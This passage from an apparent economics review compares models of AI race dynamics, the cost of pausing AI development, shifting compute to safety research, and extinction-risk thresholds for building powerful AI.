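Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model companies that divide their resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Above a critical market size, the companies race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Regulation, mergers or binding commitments can then lower the risk by changing what the companies gain from speed. In Gilson's article, Jones describes a similar trap, in which each company reasons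 that the others will continue even if it slows down. He suggests a tax on AI chips that would pay for safety research and might also slow the companies down.

A pause could cost more than any of the budgets in the table. If AI would raise economic growth from 3 to 5 percent a year, delaying it by one year would make output about 2 percent lower in every later year, for as long as the faster growth lasts. An American who loses about $1,600 a year for 30 years loses about $49,000 in total, ignoring growth and discounting. At $10 million a life, the pause is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about half a percentage point. A pause would achieve much less than this if it only postponed the danger and people didn't use the time to make AI safer.

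Gan calculates what an AI company's customers would lose if the company moved computing power into safety research during 18 months of very rapid progress. In his scenario, they give up 11.5 percent of the services they would have received in that time, or about two months' worth. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the danger is lower to begin with. If the company slowed its other research instead, customers would wait longer both for better models and for the computing power that the research was using.

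Gan presents these numbers as a scenario built on judgments about risk, and the results depend heavily on such judgments. In his model, giving up two months of one company's services removes between a third and nearly half of the risk. In Jones's baseline case, removing a third takes more than a year and a half of national output.

Society could also choose not to build powerful AI. *The Economics of p(doom)* assumes that the technology would raise growth to 30 percent a year and that people discount the future at 3 percent. Even with such large gains, it finds that society should go ahead only if the immediate risk of extinction is below 0.28 percent. Jones's baseline case leaves a risk of 0.67 percent after ten years of spending, so by this standard people would be better off without the extra growth.
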